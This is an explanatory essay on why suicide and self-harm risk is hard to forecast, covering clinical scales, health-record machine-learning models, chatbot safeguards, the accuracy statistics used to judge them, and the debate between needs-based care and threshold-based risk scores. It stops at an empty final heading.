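# Why safety risk is hardest to forecast for the most vulnerable users

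## What is being forecast, and for whom

Suicide risk prediction means estimating which people will harm themselves, and when. Clinicians rely on interviews, questionnaires and statistical scores that software computes from medical records. Social media platforms scan posts for signs of self-harm. Chatbot companies face the same task in private conversations, including those with companion chatbots, which are designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Many of these tools measure risk at one moment and act when it passes a fixed threshold, but the state of a person at risk can change within hours. Researchers disagree about how much this mismatch undermines the tools and what clinicians and companies should do instead.

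### One week and three instruments

Ana, an invented example, is 24 and made a suicide attempt three years ago. On Monday she is at work and has no suicidal thoughts. On Wednesday night, after two nights without sleep and a quarrel with her sister, she intends to end her life. By Friday she is calm. Large changes like these in one person's state over hours or days are called volatility.

Ana's clinic sends her a questionnaire once a month. If it arrives on Monday, she truthfully answers no to every question about suicidal thoughts, and the clinic has a negative result on file until the next questionnaire. If it arrives on Friday, her answer depends largely on the period the question covers. She would answer no if asked about today but yes if asked about the past month, provided she is willing to say so. King, Harness and colleagues (2025) point out in *Suicide Prevention in Youth* that some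 young people do not disclose suicidal thoughts.

The hospital bases her risk score on her records, which include her age, her diagnoses and the earlier attempt. The score may well be high, and rightly so, but it is the same on all three days because nothing in those records changed during the week.

A chatbot's filter can only flag what Ana types, so it detects nothing on days she doesn't open the app. On Monday she asks for a recipe. On Wednesday she may state her intention outright, which a filter should catch, or she may ask something that would look ordinary coming from anyone else. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes this problem and the company's remedy, the "safety summary", a short factual note about earlier warning signs. A separate model writes the note, and ChatGPT can draw on it in later chats for a limited time. With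 such a note, Wednesday's chat can still affect how ChatGPT answers Ana on Friday. Without one, ChatGPT treats Friday's chat as it did Monday's.

### Forecasting, detection and timing

Forecasting means estimating the chance that a person will act within a stated future period, while detection means recognising that a person is expressing risk now. The hospital score is a forecast, the chatbot filter is a detector, and a questionnaire can serve as either. Researchers check a forecast against what later happened to people, and a detector against what the person was expressing at the time, usually as human judges read it. A perfect detector could therefore still forecast badly, since most people who express suicidal thoughts do not go on to attempt suicide.

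How a tool should be scored depends on what it is meant to do. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, has a safeguard in which a small AI model scans active conversations for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction about suicide. When it flags a conversation, a banner appears with routes to a helpline or a trained professional. Flagging a novelist would be a mistake in a forecast of harm, but Anthropic intended the banner to appear in such cases, so it can't be judged by counting how many flagged users later came to harm.

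Research on screening also long failed to separate detecting current risk from forecasting later risk. According to King and colleagues, most studies of screening questions for young people either compared the answers with suicidal thoughts reported at the same visit, which tests detection, or followed up only the patients who had screened positive. The second design cannot show how many people the screen missed. The US project ED-STARS avoided both problems by screening 2,740 young people in emergency departments and looking for suicide attempts over the next three months among both those who screened positive and those who screened negative.

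Even a sound three-month forecast leaves some ninety days to choose from. King and colleagues separate the question of who is at risk from the question of when, and observe that most research on young people concerns factors present months or years before an attempt, which bear on who and say little about when. Two studies in their review come closer to the day:

- Ewa Czyz, a co-author of the review, and her collaborators sent daily text-message surveys for four weeks to 78 adolescents who had recently left psychiatric hospital. They then used machine learning to predict whether each would have suicidal thoughts the next day. (A more intensive method, ecological momentary assessment, puts short questions to people on their phones, often several times a day, in the course of ordinary life.)
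- Another team followed 1,094 adolescents with at least one risk factor for 18 months and had interviews concerning 105 who reported an attempt. The interviewers compared the 24 hours before the attempt with an earlier 24 hours in the same adolescent's life. Talk of suicide, withdrawal from people or activities, and trouble sleeping stood out in the accounts of both adolescents and parents.

The interview study is well suited to studying timing because it compares each adolescent with himself or herself, which cancels out lasting traits. But the researchers started from attempts and worked backwards, so they cannot estimate how likely an attempt is on a day when someone has slept badly. Most bad nights are not followed by an attempt. The accounts also come from people who already knew how the day had ended.

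### Thoughts, plans, attempts and deaths

The Czyz study predicted suicidal thoughts, and the interview study concerned suicide attempts. These are different outcomes rather than two steps toward one result, so the terms need to be used carefully.

Suicidal ideation is thinking about ending one's life, from a passing wish to be dead to an explicit plan with some details decided. Self-harm is deliberate self-injury or self-poisoning, whatever the intent. A suicide attempt is self-harm with at least some intent to die. Suicide death is the rarest of these outcomes and the main one that prevention is meant to avert.

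A finding about suicidal thoughts does not carry over to attempts or deaths, partly because the groups differ so much in size. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* cites a figure from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, a US charity, that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. Far fewer attempt suicide in a year and far fewer still die, so most of the people a model identifies as having suicidal thoughts will not act on them. The things that bring on suicidal thoughts may also differ from the things that move someone from thinking to acting. In the Czyz study, the strongest predictor of next-day suicidal thoughts was how long the thoughts had been lasting, though a version of the model without any question about suicidal thoughts also did reasonably well. Neither result shows which of many days with suicidal thoughts will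 end in an attempt.

The choice of outcome also affects who is missing from the data. A model trained on hospital admissions for self-harm has data on some patients who had no wish to die, but none on people who harmed themselves and stayed at home. The 105 adolescents in the interview study had all survived, so the interviews cannot be used to test whether the same signs precede deaths, although it is reasonable to guess that they do.

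### How to score a forecast

A threshold is the score or set of criteria that triggers a safeguard. For example, the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions, one of the screens in ED-STARS, is positive if a patient answers yes to any of its four questions or refuses to answer.

Suppose a clinic scores 1,000 invented people once, flags everyone above its threshold, and waits a year.

| | Attempt within the year | No attempt | Total |
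|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 | 98 | 108 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 882 | 892 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome within a stated period, here 20 of 1,000 people, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the test flags, here 10 of 20, or 50%. Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom the test does not flag, here 882 of 980, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the test flags, here 98 of 980, or 10%.

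Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who turn out to have the outcome. Here it is 10 of 108, about 9%. The positive likelihood ratio is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds of an attempt. It equals sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, here 50% over 10%, or 5. Before the test, the odds of an attempt were 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. Among flagged people they are 10 to 98, or 5 to 49. The flag is informative, but about ten in eleven flagged people still make no attempt because attempts are so uncommon overall.

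All of these figures except the base rate change with the threshold. If the clinic lowers it, the flagged row gains some of the ten people it missed, along with many others who did not make an attempt. The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a single threshold. It is the chance that a model scores a random case above a random non-case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table contains 20 × 980 = 19,600 pairs of one person who made an attempt and one who did not. If the person who made an attempt has the higher score in 15,680 of them, the AUC is 0.80. Readers cannot tell from the AUC alone how many people the clinic would flag, or how many of them it would flag wrongly.

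The table also has one entry per person, so Ana stays in the same cell all year, whatever happens to her on a given Wednesday. Forecasting when an attempt will happen would require an entry for each person on each day, which makes 365,000 entries for the same 20 attempts. A model can get a good AUC on the yearly table by ranking people correctly, even if it cannot predict the day of any attempt.

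A static safeguard, such as the clinic's yearly score, relies on a one-time assessment or a fixed rule that nobody updates as the person changes. A filter that judges each message alone against the same cut-off is a less obvious example. It assesses new information each time, but its rule ignores how the person has been. The right cut-off is hard to set in either case. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that some content had got past its blocks, usually because a classifier had underestimated the content's severity, and said it was adjusting its thresholds.

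The action taken above the threshold also varies widely. A banner does little harm to a wrongly flagged user. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a more serious step, in which the company may alert a friend or relative whom an adult user has nominated, after automated systems and trained reviewers detect signs of concern. Speed matters as well as accuracy. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discussed suicidal thoughts explicitly on more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to a parent, and no alert came. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese report drawing on Reuters, OpenAI replied that the tests did not accurately reflect its protections because a new link can take hours to become active.

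A universal safeguard applies to every user, so it needs no risk threshold or judgement of who is in danger. OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions, and that rule applies to Ana on both Monday and Wednesday. Universal screening, which King and colleagues recommend in healthcare settings, differs because every patient answers the questions, but the answers determine who gets a further assessment.

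### Who counts as vulnerable

A vulnerable user is someone whose present state or history makes serious harm more likely than it is for most users, such as a person with suicidal thoughts or a recent attempt. Ana's history makes her vulnerable all week, but her vulnerability matters most on Wednesday, when her state also puts her at risk.

Some of what makes people vulnerable, such as age, changes slowly enough that a single check can be useful. Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai to be 18 or over and has them affirm it when they open an account, and OpenAI adds protections when it knows that a user is under 18. Other conditions last for weeks. King and colleagues describe the period after a psychiatric admission as one of high risk, in which suicidal thinking varies from day to day. Still other conditions may pass overnight. In one of OpenAI's examples, a person who has not slept for two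 nights enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that they are invincible and can drive around the clock.

The label has to cover both traits and passing states. A list drawn only from histories would miss anyone whose first crisis comes with nothing on file, and hospital screening regularly finds risk that no one had recognised. A list drawn only from present states would treat Ana on Friday like any other user. The Czyz model supports including both, since each adolescent's average over many days and the previous day's departure from that average both helped its predictions.

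### How many people this concerns

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. It also estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people fall into more than one group. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users when these estimates were published in October 2025, and Platformer calculated that 0.15% came to 1.2 million people.

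ChatGPT had grown to 900 million weekly users by February 2026, and BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported the company's next milestone in July. By December, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. If the share had stayed at 0.15%, that would mean about 1.8 million users a week. The share may have changed, since OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods and users changed. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* also notes that one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once.

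These figures count detected cases, so they are subject to the errors of detecting something very rare. A system that wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 would have added 400,000 people to a count of 1.2 million. The user figure also leaves out everyone who was in crisis but wrote nothing explicit, and it does not measure how many users later harmed themselves.

The 1.2 million are also not a fixed group. The total for a year would be 1.2 million if the same people showed these signs every week, and 62 million if they were different people each week. The actual total is somewhere in between, depending on how long such states last. Even if a company could list every vulnerable user one week, the list would be out of date the next, and the company could not tell by how much from the weekly percentage.

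Opinions on what clinicians and companies should do for these people fall into roughly four groups. Some clinicians and researchers would stop sorting people by predicted risk and offer care based on each person's needs. Defenders of risk scores reply that a score with a well-chosen threshold can direct scarce help to people who would otherwise go without it. Others want to keep reassessing each person and adjust the safeguards when that person changes. Some would focus on safeguards that apply to every user, which work without anyone knowing who is in danger on a given night.

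## The case against sorting people by predicted risk

Several researchers who have measured how well suicide prediction works want clinicians to stop using it to decide who gets help. They include Matthew Spittal, Keith Hawton, Nav Kapur, Greg Carter and Matthew Large. They point out that most people labelled high-risk do not go on to harm themselves, while many of those who do were labelled low-risk. A service that allocates care by label will therefore misdirect much of it and turn away people who need it. Some treatments reduce repeat self-harm without clinicians first sorting patients by risk, so these researchers would give everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm a needs assessment and effective aftercare.

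### Fifty years of scales

*Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) traces doubts about predicting suicide back to the 1950s. Clinicians nevertheless adopted many rating scales, such as the Beck Hopelessness Scale, and hospitals often attached a treatment pathway to each risk category. In 1983, Pokorny published a landmark study that had followed psychiatric patients over time. Many facts about the patients were statistically related to suicide, but Pokorny concluded that no combination of them usefully identified which patients would die by suicide.

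*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) pooled 365 studies from five decades. Prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome, and it had not improved over that time. One objection is that sensible clinicians don't rely on a single risk factor, and the studies had rarely tested combinations.

Large, Galletly and colleagues (2017), in *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment*, describe a meta-analysis of 37 studies that sorted psychiatric patients by suicide risk. Over an average of five years, 5.5% of high-risk patients and 1% of lower-risk patients died by suicide. But 44% of the suicides were in the lower-risk groups, and models with ten or more factors did no better than models with two. Large and colleagues infer that most of the uncertainty is due to chance, such as the later course of an illness,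 and that a longer interview would not remove it. They may be right, but adding more factors of the same kind can't show how much different or more recent information would help.

According to the University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used to predict suicide risk*, most risk scales that researchers tested on patients who had self-harmed did no better than ratings by clinicians or by the patients themselves, and some did considerably worse.

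### How guidelines turned against risk categories

In its 2016 self-harm guideline, written by Carter, Large and others, the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Psychiatrists advised against allocating treatment by risk category. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence took the same position in *Self-harm* (2022). It advised that clinicians should not use risk tools, scales or a division into low, medium and high risk to predict suicide or repeat self-harm, or to decide whom to treat or discharge. This advice was still current in May 2026.

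The NICE committee judged the tools inaccurate. It also objected that risk categories imply that risk is static, and it hoped for fewer "arbitrary thresholds" to accessing care. In April 2025, NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* extended the advice from people who have self-harmed to all mental health care in England. Its main stated reason is that suicidal impulses can shift in minutes. Endorsers include the Royal College of Psychiatrists and Samaritans.

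US guidance is less opposed to risk prediction. *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention* (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2026) contrasts the English position with the 2024 guideline from the US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense, which supports screening with validated tools as part of routine care. The US guideline treats the effect of prediction models on suicide rates as unknown and makes studying it a research priority.

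### What 53 machine-learning studies found

Franklin and colleagues had proposed replacing lists of risk factors with machine-learning algorithms. By 2025 researchers had built enough of these for Spittal, Guo and colleagues, including Hawton, Kapur and Carter, to review the results in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (*PLOS Medicine*, 2025).

The team searched eight databases for algorithms that predicted suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. It excluded studies that relied on people's own reports of attempts, and another 48 that gave too little data to calculate accuracy. The remaining 53 studies covered 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm. Where a study offered several results, the team usually chose one that favoured the algorithm, such as the result from the best-fitting model or from the longest follow-up,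 which gives the highest positive predictive value.

The pooled results depend heavily on the studies' design. In a cohort study, researchers take a whole group of patients and see which ones have the outcome, usually by looking back through old records. In a case-control study, they start with people who had the outcome and compare them with people who did not.

| Outcome and design | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive likelihood ratio | Positive predictive value | AUC |
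|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort | 45% | 95% | 9.9 | 6% | 0.69 |
| Self-harm, cohort | 46% | 95% | 9.4 | 17% | 0.80 |
| Self-harm, case-control | 82% | 91% | 9.2 | 16% | 0.93 |
| Either outcome, cohort | 46% | 93% | 6.5 | 9% | 0.80 |

Sensitivity ranges from 45% to 82%, specificity from 91% to 95%, and positive predictive value from 6% to 17%. The 82% comes only from case-control studies. In all three cohort rows, the algorithms missed more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died.

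People flagged by the algorithms had six to ten times the odds of the outcome compared with people who were not flagged. Spittal and colleagues still conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for choosing who gets intensive care, and no better than the older scales. They think suicide algorithms meet one of the twelve standard principles for a screening programme and partly meet another, and they see no reason to change the guidelines.

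The review extends this verdict to algorithms with "dynamic risk formulation", which make some allowance for change in risk, but it cites only three of them. It is therefore much stronger evidence against one-time scores than against continual updating.

### Why case-control studies flatter a model

Researchers who run a case-control study decide how many cases to include, and they often make cases half of the sample. With the cohort results for self-harm, a sensitivity of 46% and a specificity of 95%, a model tested on 100 cases and 100 controls would flag 46 people correctly and 5 wrongly, for a positive predictive value of 90%. In a group where 2.1% of people harm themselves within a year, the average across the cohort studies, the same model's positive predictive value is about 17%. Spittal and colleagues removed this distortion by applying the cohort base rates to both designs, which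 is why the two self-harm rows are so close, at 16% and 17%.

The correction has no effect on sensitivity, because sensitivity is calculated only from people who had the outcome. The gap between 82% and 46% must have another cause, likely the choice of controls. A Turkish team in the review compared emergency patients who had attempted suicide with healthy people. An American team compared patients treated for self-harm with patients who had no history of it. Those groups should be fairly easy to tell apart. A clinician in an emergency department has the harder job of predicting which of many distressed patients will come back.

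The reviewers rated three of the 53 studies at low risk of bias, 26 at high risk and 24 at unclear risk. Poor patient selection was the most common serious fault. It tends to make a model look more accurate than it is, so published algorithms may perform worse than their reported figures suggest, which supports the case against using them. The bias is weaker evidence about what a carefully built model could do, and Seyedsalehi and Fazel regard most of the faults in these studies as avoidable. Reported results for some individual models are better than the pooled figures.

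### What a false "low risk" label does

If 210 of 10,000 patients will need hospital treatment for self-harm within a year, the pooled cohort results imply that the model will flag about 97 of them and miss the other 113. It will also flag about 490 people who will not need treatment. Among the 9,400 or so patients without a flag, 1.2% will need treatment, compared with 2.1% of the whole group. Patients labelled "low risk" therefore still have a little over half the average risk, so the label is a poor reason to send someone home without help.

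The true share of missed cases could be somewhat under half, because the margins of error around the three cohort estimates of sensitivity reach up to 55%, 58% and 63%. The share also depends on the threshold. When a study reported several thresholds, the reviewers used the one that flags only the top 5% of scores, and a lower threshold would miss fewer people.

The harm comes from how clinicians respond to the rating. Teismann and colleagues write that clinicians usually do little to prevent suicide after a low rating, and that in the worst case the patient gets no effective treatment, or almost no follow-up after leaving hospital. After a high rating, clinicians may postpone trauma therapy or restrict the patient's freedom of movement, although about 95% of patients with that rating do not die by suicide. Large and colleagues therefore want doctors to use involuntary treatment for suicide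 risk very sparingly. They are equally firm that a low rating should not keep anyone from a hospital stay they want.

According to NHS England, 17 people die by suicide in the UK each day. Five of them are in contact with mental health services, and clinicians had rated four of those five at low or no risk at their last contact. A low rating should therefore give little comfort. But these figures don't prove NHS England's conclusion that the ratings contain no useful information, because that also depends on how many patients are rated low or no risk. If clinicians gave that rating to 95% of all patients (an invented figure), the other 5% would account for a fifth of the deaths, four times their share of patients.

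A *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023), which asks training bodies to comply with the NICE guideline, contains a plainer mistake. It treats a positive predictive value below 5% as proof that the tools are "wrong over 95% of the time". That is true only of the people they flag. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, about 91% of the flags were wrong, yet the test put 892 people in the right group. (Flagging nobody would have put 980 in the right group, so overall accuracy is not much of a defence either.)

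### Assessing needs instead

Spittal and colleagues want hospitals to assess and respond to the needs of every patient who has self-harmed, treat the risk factors that can be changed, and provide aftercare that is known to work. The assessment covers the person's history, current problems that could change, upcoming events, and sources of support. NICE wants a mental health professional to carry it out as early as possible, without waiting for medical treatment to finish.

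Suppose Ana had harmed herself on that Wednesday night and gone to hospital. By Friday she is calm, and a clinician with a checklist might well rate her as low risk. A clinician assessing her needs would ask what led up to Wednesday and hear about the two nights without sleep and the quarrel with her sister. Someone can help with both problems, whatever her chance of another attempt. Ana and the clinician might also write a safety plan listing her warning signs, ways of coping, and people to contact. She could use it on the next bad night, even if nobody had predicted when that would be.

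For someone whose state changes quickly, the best feature of this approach is that the clinician only needs to know what tends to make a night dangerous and what has helped before, not which night will be dangerous.

The evidence for assessing people's needs instead is encouraging but uneven. NICE cites research in which assessment by mental health specialists had an important benefit in reducing repeat self-harm over twelve months. However, its committee relied mostly on its members' own knowledge and experience to decide in detail what an assessment should include. Teismann and colleagues report that a health service on Australia's Gold Coast replaced risk categories with an assessment of needs and of the severity of suicidal thoughts. Repeat presentations for suicide attempts fell by 35%, but this is an association, and other changes at the service may have contributed.

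### Scarce care still needs a rule

Seyedsalehi and Fazel argue that well-tested tools could help hospitals direct their limited resources, and that NICE had little basis for ruling them out. NICE's evidence review on risk assessment included two studies, which both compared the predictions of different kinds of staff. Neither compared care with a tool to care without one. Seyedsalehi and Fazel accept that services might use low scores to deny care, but nobody has tested whether that happens more often with tools than without them. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Fazel helped to develop a family of prediction tools called OxRisk, and Carter, a co-author of the 2025 review, led the 2016 guideline that the review supports.

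Spittal and colleagues address the rationing argument by describing a simulation of tests with 95% specificity. In the simulation, a programme of contact and follow-up could be cost-effective if the test's sensitivity was at least 17%, and cognitive behavioural therapy could be if it was at least 36%. The pooled cohort results meet both thresholds. The reviewers object that few patients would get the treatment and that most later cases would score too low to be offered it.

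That objection is good if the alternative is to treat everyone, but much weaker if the number of places is fixed. In the example of 10,000 patients, a service that filled 587 places by score would reach 97 of the 210 people who later need treatment, while a lottery would reach about 12. Real services rely on clinicians rather than lotteries, but clinicians' forecasts have a poor record too. Teismann and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of patients leaving inpatient care, which found that clinicians had rated 70% of those who later injured themselves as not at risk.

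How much this matters depends on the kind of care. A hospital can offer a safety plan and a follow-up call to everyone who comes in after self-harm, but it can't offer everyone a bed. Even the care offered to everyone goes to a selected group, though the criterion is a past event rather than a forecast. A chatbot company with more than a billion weekly users has no comparable event to use as a criterion, and it could not arrange a clinical interview for each user.

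NICE also had to ration aftercare. Its committee thought that all patients would ideally get it within 48 hours but doubted that services had the capacity, so it reserved the 48-hour standard for people with "ongoing safety concerns". NICE requires every assessment to include a "risk formulation", which considers safety concerns alongside the person's strengths and difficulties. NHS England rules out labelling risk as low, medium or high, but it wants staff to tell colleagues how concerned they are and over what period, for example "I'm very concerned about their safety today".

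These are judgements of risk, but they are still better than a category in a file, because a judgement about "today" applies only to that day and because a patient who causes less concern should still get an assessment and a care plan. But Teismann and colleagues concede that an assessment of needs gives no rule for when to act or with whom. They would also assess how severe the person's suicidal thoughts are now, and give more care to those in more serious danger. They admit that this does not fully solve the statistical problem, since most severely suicidal patients will not die soon and some patients who do die soon will have seemed less ill.

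The better argument for needs-based care is therefore that mistakes do less damage when every patient gets some help, since its supporters can't claim that a clinician's concern is a more accurate forecast than a score. The argument depends on the service having enough staff to see everyone. Otherwise, the patients who worry staff least will wait longest, much as they would have with a low-risk label.

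## The case for risk scores with a well-chosen threshold

When a service cannot see everyone, someone has to decide who goes first. Ronald Kessler, Gregory Simon, Colin Walsh, Kate Bentley and other US researchers think a statistical score can improve that decision. They accept that most people with a high score will not attempt suicide, but think the score is still useful if it directs help better than chance or a clinician's unaided judgement would. They consider a low positive predictive value acceptable when the help is inexpensive and safe. A score that justifies a phone call may not justify a stay on a locked ward, because an unnecessary stay burdens the patient far more than an unnecessary call.

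### How a health-record model works

Simon, Johnson and colleagues (2018) built the models in *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* from the records of seven US health systems. The data covered almost 20 million visits by about 3 million patients aged 13 or over. Each was either a visit to a mental health clinic or a primary care visit with a recorded mental health diagnosis.

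For each visit, software searches up to five years of records and fills in a long list of yes-or-no items. These include whether a doctor diagnosed depression in the past 90 days, the past year or the past five years, and whether the patient had a psychiatric hospital stay or a new prescription. The list also includes earlier answers to a questionnaire item about how often the patient thinks about death or self-harm. Including combinations of items, there were 313 possible predictors.

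The researchers then looked for a suicide attempt or death in the 90 days after each visit. On a random 65% of visits, they fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the predictors into a probability. They added a penalty, called LASSO, that shrinks the weights of weak predictors to zero. For attempts after mental health visits, 94 predictors kept non-zero weights. Diagnoses of depression and drug abuse, a recent psychiatric admission, an earlier attempt, and thoughts of death or self-harm nearly every day were among the most heavily weighted. Any clinician would recognise these predictors, and the model adds consistency by weighing them in the same way for every patient.

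On the other 35% of visits, the AUC for attempts was 0.85. This figure may be slightly too high because the researchers split the data by visit rather than by person, so one patient's visits could be in both the training and test sets.

More elaborate methods seem to add little. In *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, Shortreed and colleagues (2023) used data from 25.8 million visits and found that simple models did nearly as well as complex ones. If so, prediction is probably limited by what the records contain.

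### How risk concentrates at the top

Simon and colleagues ranked the mental health visits in their test sample by score and counted the attempts in each band.

| Band of scores | Attempt within 90 days | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5% | 12.7% | 10% |
| Next 0.5% | 8.1% | 6% |
| Next 4% | 4.2% | 27% |
| Next 5% | 1.8% | 15% |
| Next 15% | 0.9% | 21% |
| Next 25% | 0.3% | 13% |
| Bottom 50% | 0.1% | 8% |

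Attempts were roughly a hundred times as common after visits with risk scores in the top 1% as after visits in the bottom half. Visits in the top 5% accounted for 43% of attempts and 48% of suicide deaths. The questionnaire item alone does worse. In earlier work by the same group, the 6% of patients who reported frequent thoughts of death or self-harm accounted for about a third of attempts and deaths. Another third occurred among patients who reported no such thoughts.

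More than half of the attempts still followed visits outside the top 5%. The table counts visits rather than people, and an attempt counts once for every visit in the 90 days before it, so the study's 24,133 attempts appear as the outcome of about 89,000 visits. A patient who came every week therefore has much more influence on the results than one who came once.

Coley, Walker and colleagues (2021) examined this problem in *Clinical risk prediction models and informative cluster size*, using 1,518,968 outpatient mental health visits, also from seven health systems. They note that people who receive more care tend to be sicker and at higher risk. Spittal and colleagues list that study's model with a sensitivity of 49.1% and a specificity of 92.0% for self-harm within 90 days, which followed 0.7% of visits. Both figures are close to the pooled results for cohort studies.

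### Scores against clinicians' judgement

The fairest comparison for a risk score is the judgment of the clinician who would otherwise decide. *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians' Assessments of Suicide Risk* (Nonacs, 2025) summarises a cohort study in which Bentley and her collaborators made this comparison at 12 hospitals in Massachusetts. Clinicians assessed 89,957 patients and rated their risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. The researchers gave machine-learning models the 87 items recorded in those assessments and looked for emergency visits for a suicide attempt.

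| Setting | Attempt within 90 days | AUC of clinicians' rating | AUC of best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient | 0.12% | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Inpatient | 0.79% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Emergency department | 2.40% | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The models did better in every setting, and the gap was widest in emergency departments, where clinicians were not far above guessing. At one threshold, Spittal and colleagues report a sensitivity of 69.7%, a specificity of 86.9% and a positive predictive value of 2.2% over 180 days. (They give the sample as 812,114, which appears to count assessments, about nine per patient.)

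But the models depended on the clinicians, who had asked the questions and written down the answers. The study is good evidence that software combines such answers better than people do, but it doesn't show that software could replace the interview. Part of the gap may also come from the rating scale, which had only four grades. Many pairs of patients therefore tied, and a tie counts as half a correct ranking. A correct high rating will also look wrong if it leads to help that prevents an attempt.

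Nock, Millner and colleagues, in *Prediction of Suicide Attempts Using Clinician Assessment, Patient Self-report* (2022), studied 1,818 adults who came to one hospital's emergency department with psychiatric problems. For attempts within a month, the AUC was 0.67 for clinicians' assessments, 0.71 for health records and 0.76 for a questionnaire patients filled in on a tablet. A model combining the record score with 20 of the patients' answers reached 0.77. Of the quarter of patients it rated at highest risk, 31% attempted suicide within a month, accounting for 65% of all attempts.

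The comparison is somewhat unfair to the clinicians, because the researchers asked them how likely an attempt was if the patient went untreated. About 40% of patients did not complete the one-month survey, and the margins of error are too wide to rank the three sources with confidence.

Record-based algorithms sometimes outperform questionnaires. *Screening and Risk Algorithms for Detecting Pediatric Suicide Risk* (Aseltine, Sacco and colleagues, 2025) compared in-person screening with a record-based algorithm in 19,653 young emergency patients. When each flagged 8.1% of patients, the algorithm found 51% of those who later attempted suicide and the screen found 37%. The algorithm found 125 young people whom the screen missed, but the screen found 55 whom the algorithm missed, which is a good reason to use both.

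### Net benefit

Whether a predictive value of 2% or 4% is good enough depends on what happens to the people flagged. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue that critics focus too much on predictive value and that the right threshold varies with the clinical setting. They would also rather give clinicians an estimated probability than a label of high or low risk.

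Net benefit is a way of building the consequences into the score's evaluation. Let p be the lowest risk at which a service thinks its help is worth giving. A service that sets p at 2% is willing to help 50 people in order to reach one who would otherwise attempt suicide. It accepts 49 false alarms for each hit, so each false alarm cancels 1/49 of a hit. In general the fraction is p/(1 − p), which gives:

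net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here n is the number of people scored. Researchers use the same formula in other fields. *Validation of the Toronto recurrence inference using machine-learning* applies it to liver cancer that returns after a transplant. In an example from *When impact trials are not feasible*, a doctor would rather prepare five kidney patients for dialysis too early than one too late. For that doctor the odds are 1 to 5, so p is 16.7%.

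Suppose a service scores 100,000 outpatients once, with the same base rate and accuracy as the Coley model. It flags 344 of the 700 who will harm themselves within 90 days and 7,944 of the 99,300 who will not. The table gives the net benefit per 100,000 people, where one unit is the benefit of correctly flagging one person who will harm themselves.

| Policy | p = 2% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Help nobody | 0 | 0 |
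| Help those flagged | +182 | −74 |
| Help everybody | −1,327 | −4,526 |

At p = 2%, the false alarms cancel 7,944/49, or about 162, of the 344 hits, and flagging is the best of the three policies. At p = 5%, each false alarm cancels 1/19 of a hit, so together they cancel about 418, more than the 344 hits, and the service would do better to help nobody. With this cut-off, flagging is the best policy for any p between about 0.4% and 4.1%. The upper limit is the positive predictive value. For something as cheap as a leaflet, p might fall below 0.4%, and then everyone should get it.

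A service with p at 5% could also raise its cut-off. If it flagged only the top 1% of visits in the study by Simon and colleagues, it would get about 104 hits and 896 false alarms per 100,000 visits, for a net benefit of about +57. A well-chosen threshold therefore depends on the help on offer, and a hospital with several kinds of help needs several thresholds. Simon and colleagues suggest a structured risk assessment when the predicted 90-day risk exceeds 5%, and a personal safety plan when it exceeds 10%.

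They mistakenly equate those levels with the top 5% and top 1% of scores. The average risk in the top 5% was 5.4%, but four-fifths of that group were in a band where the average was 4.2%, so many of them must have been below 5%. Helping everyone above a cut-off can be worthwhile on average even when helping those just above it is not.

Setting the cut-off at p also requires the predicted probabilities to be right, a property called calibration. In the study by Simon and colleagues, the model predicted a rate of 13.0% for the top band, and the observed rate was 12.7%. Other models have been less well calibrated. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* describes one whose developers gave people who died by suicide 124 times the weight of people who did not. Such a model may still rank people well, but its probabilities will be far too high.

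Few studies have judged models in this way. In *Evaluating the clinical utility of an easily applicable prediction model*, Miché, Strippoli and colleagues (2024) wrote that no study had focused mainly on whether long-term forecasts of suicide attempts are clinically useful. *Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* is a newer example that studied people receiving medication for opioid dependence. At thresholds (p) below a 0.06% risk over 30 days, screening everyone was about as good as using the model. The model was better at higher thresholds, but its net benefit fell almost to zero by a threshold of 10%.

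### What accuracy is worth paying for

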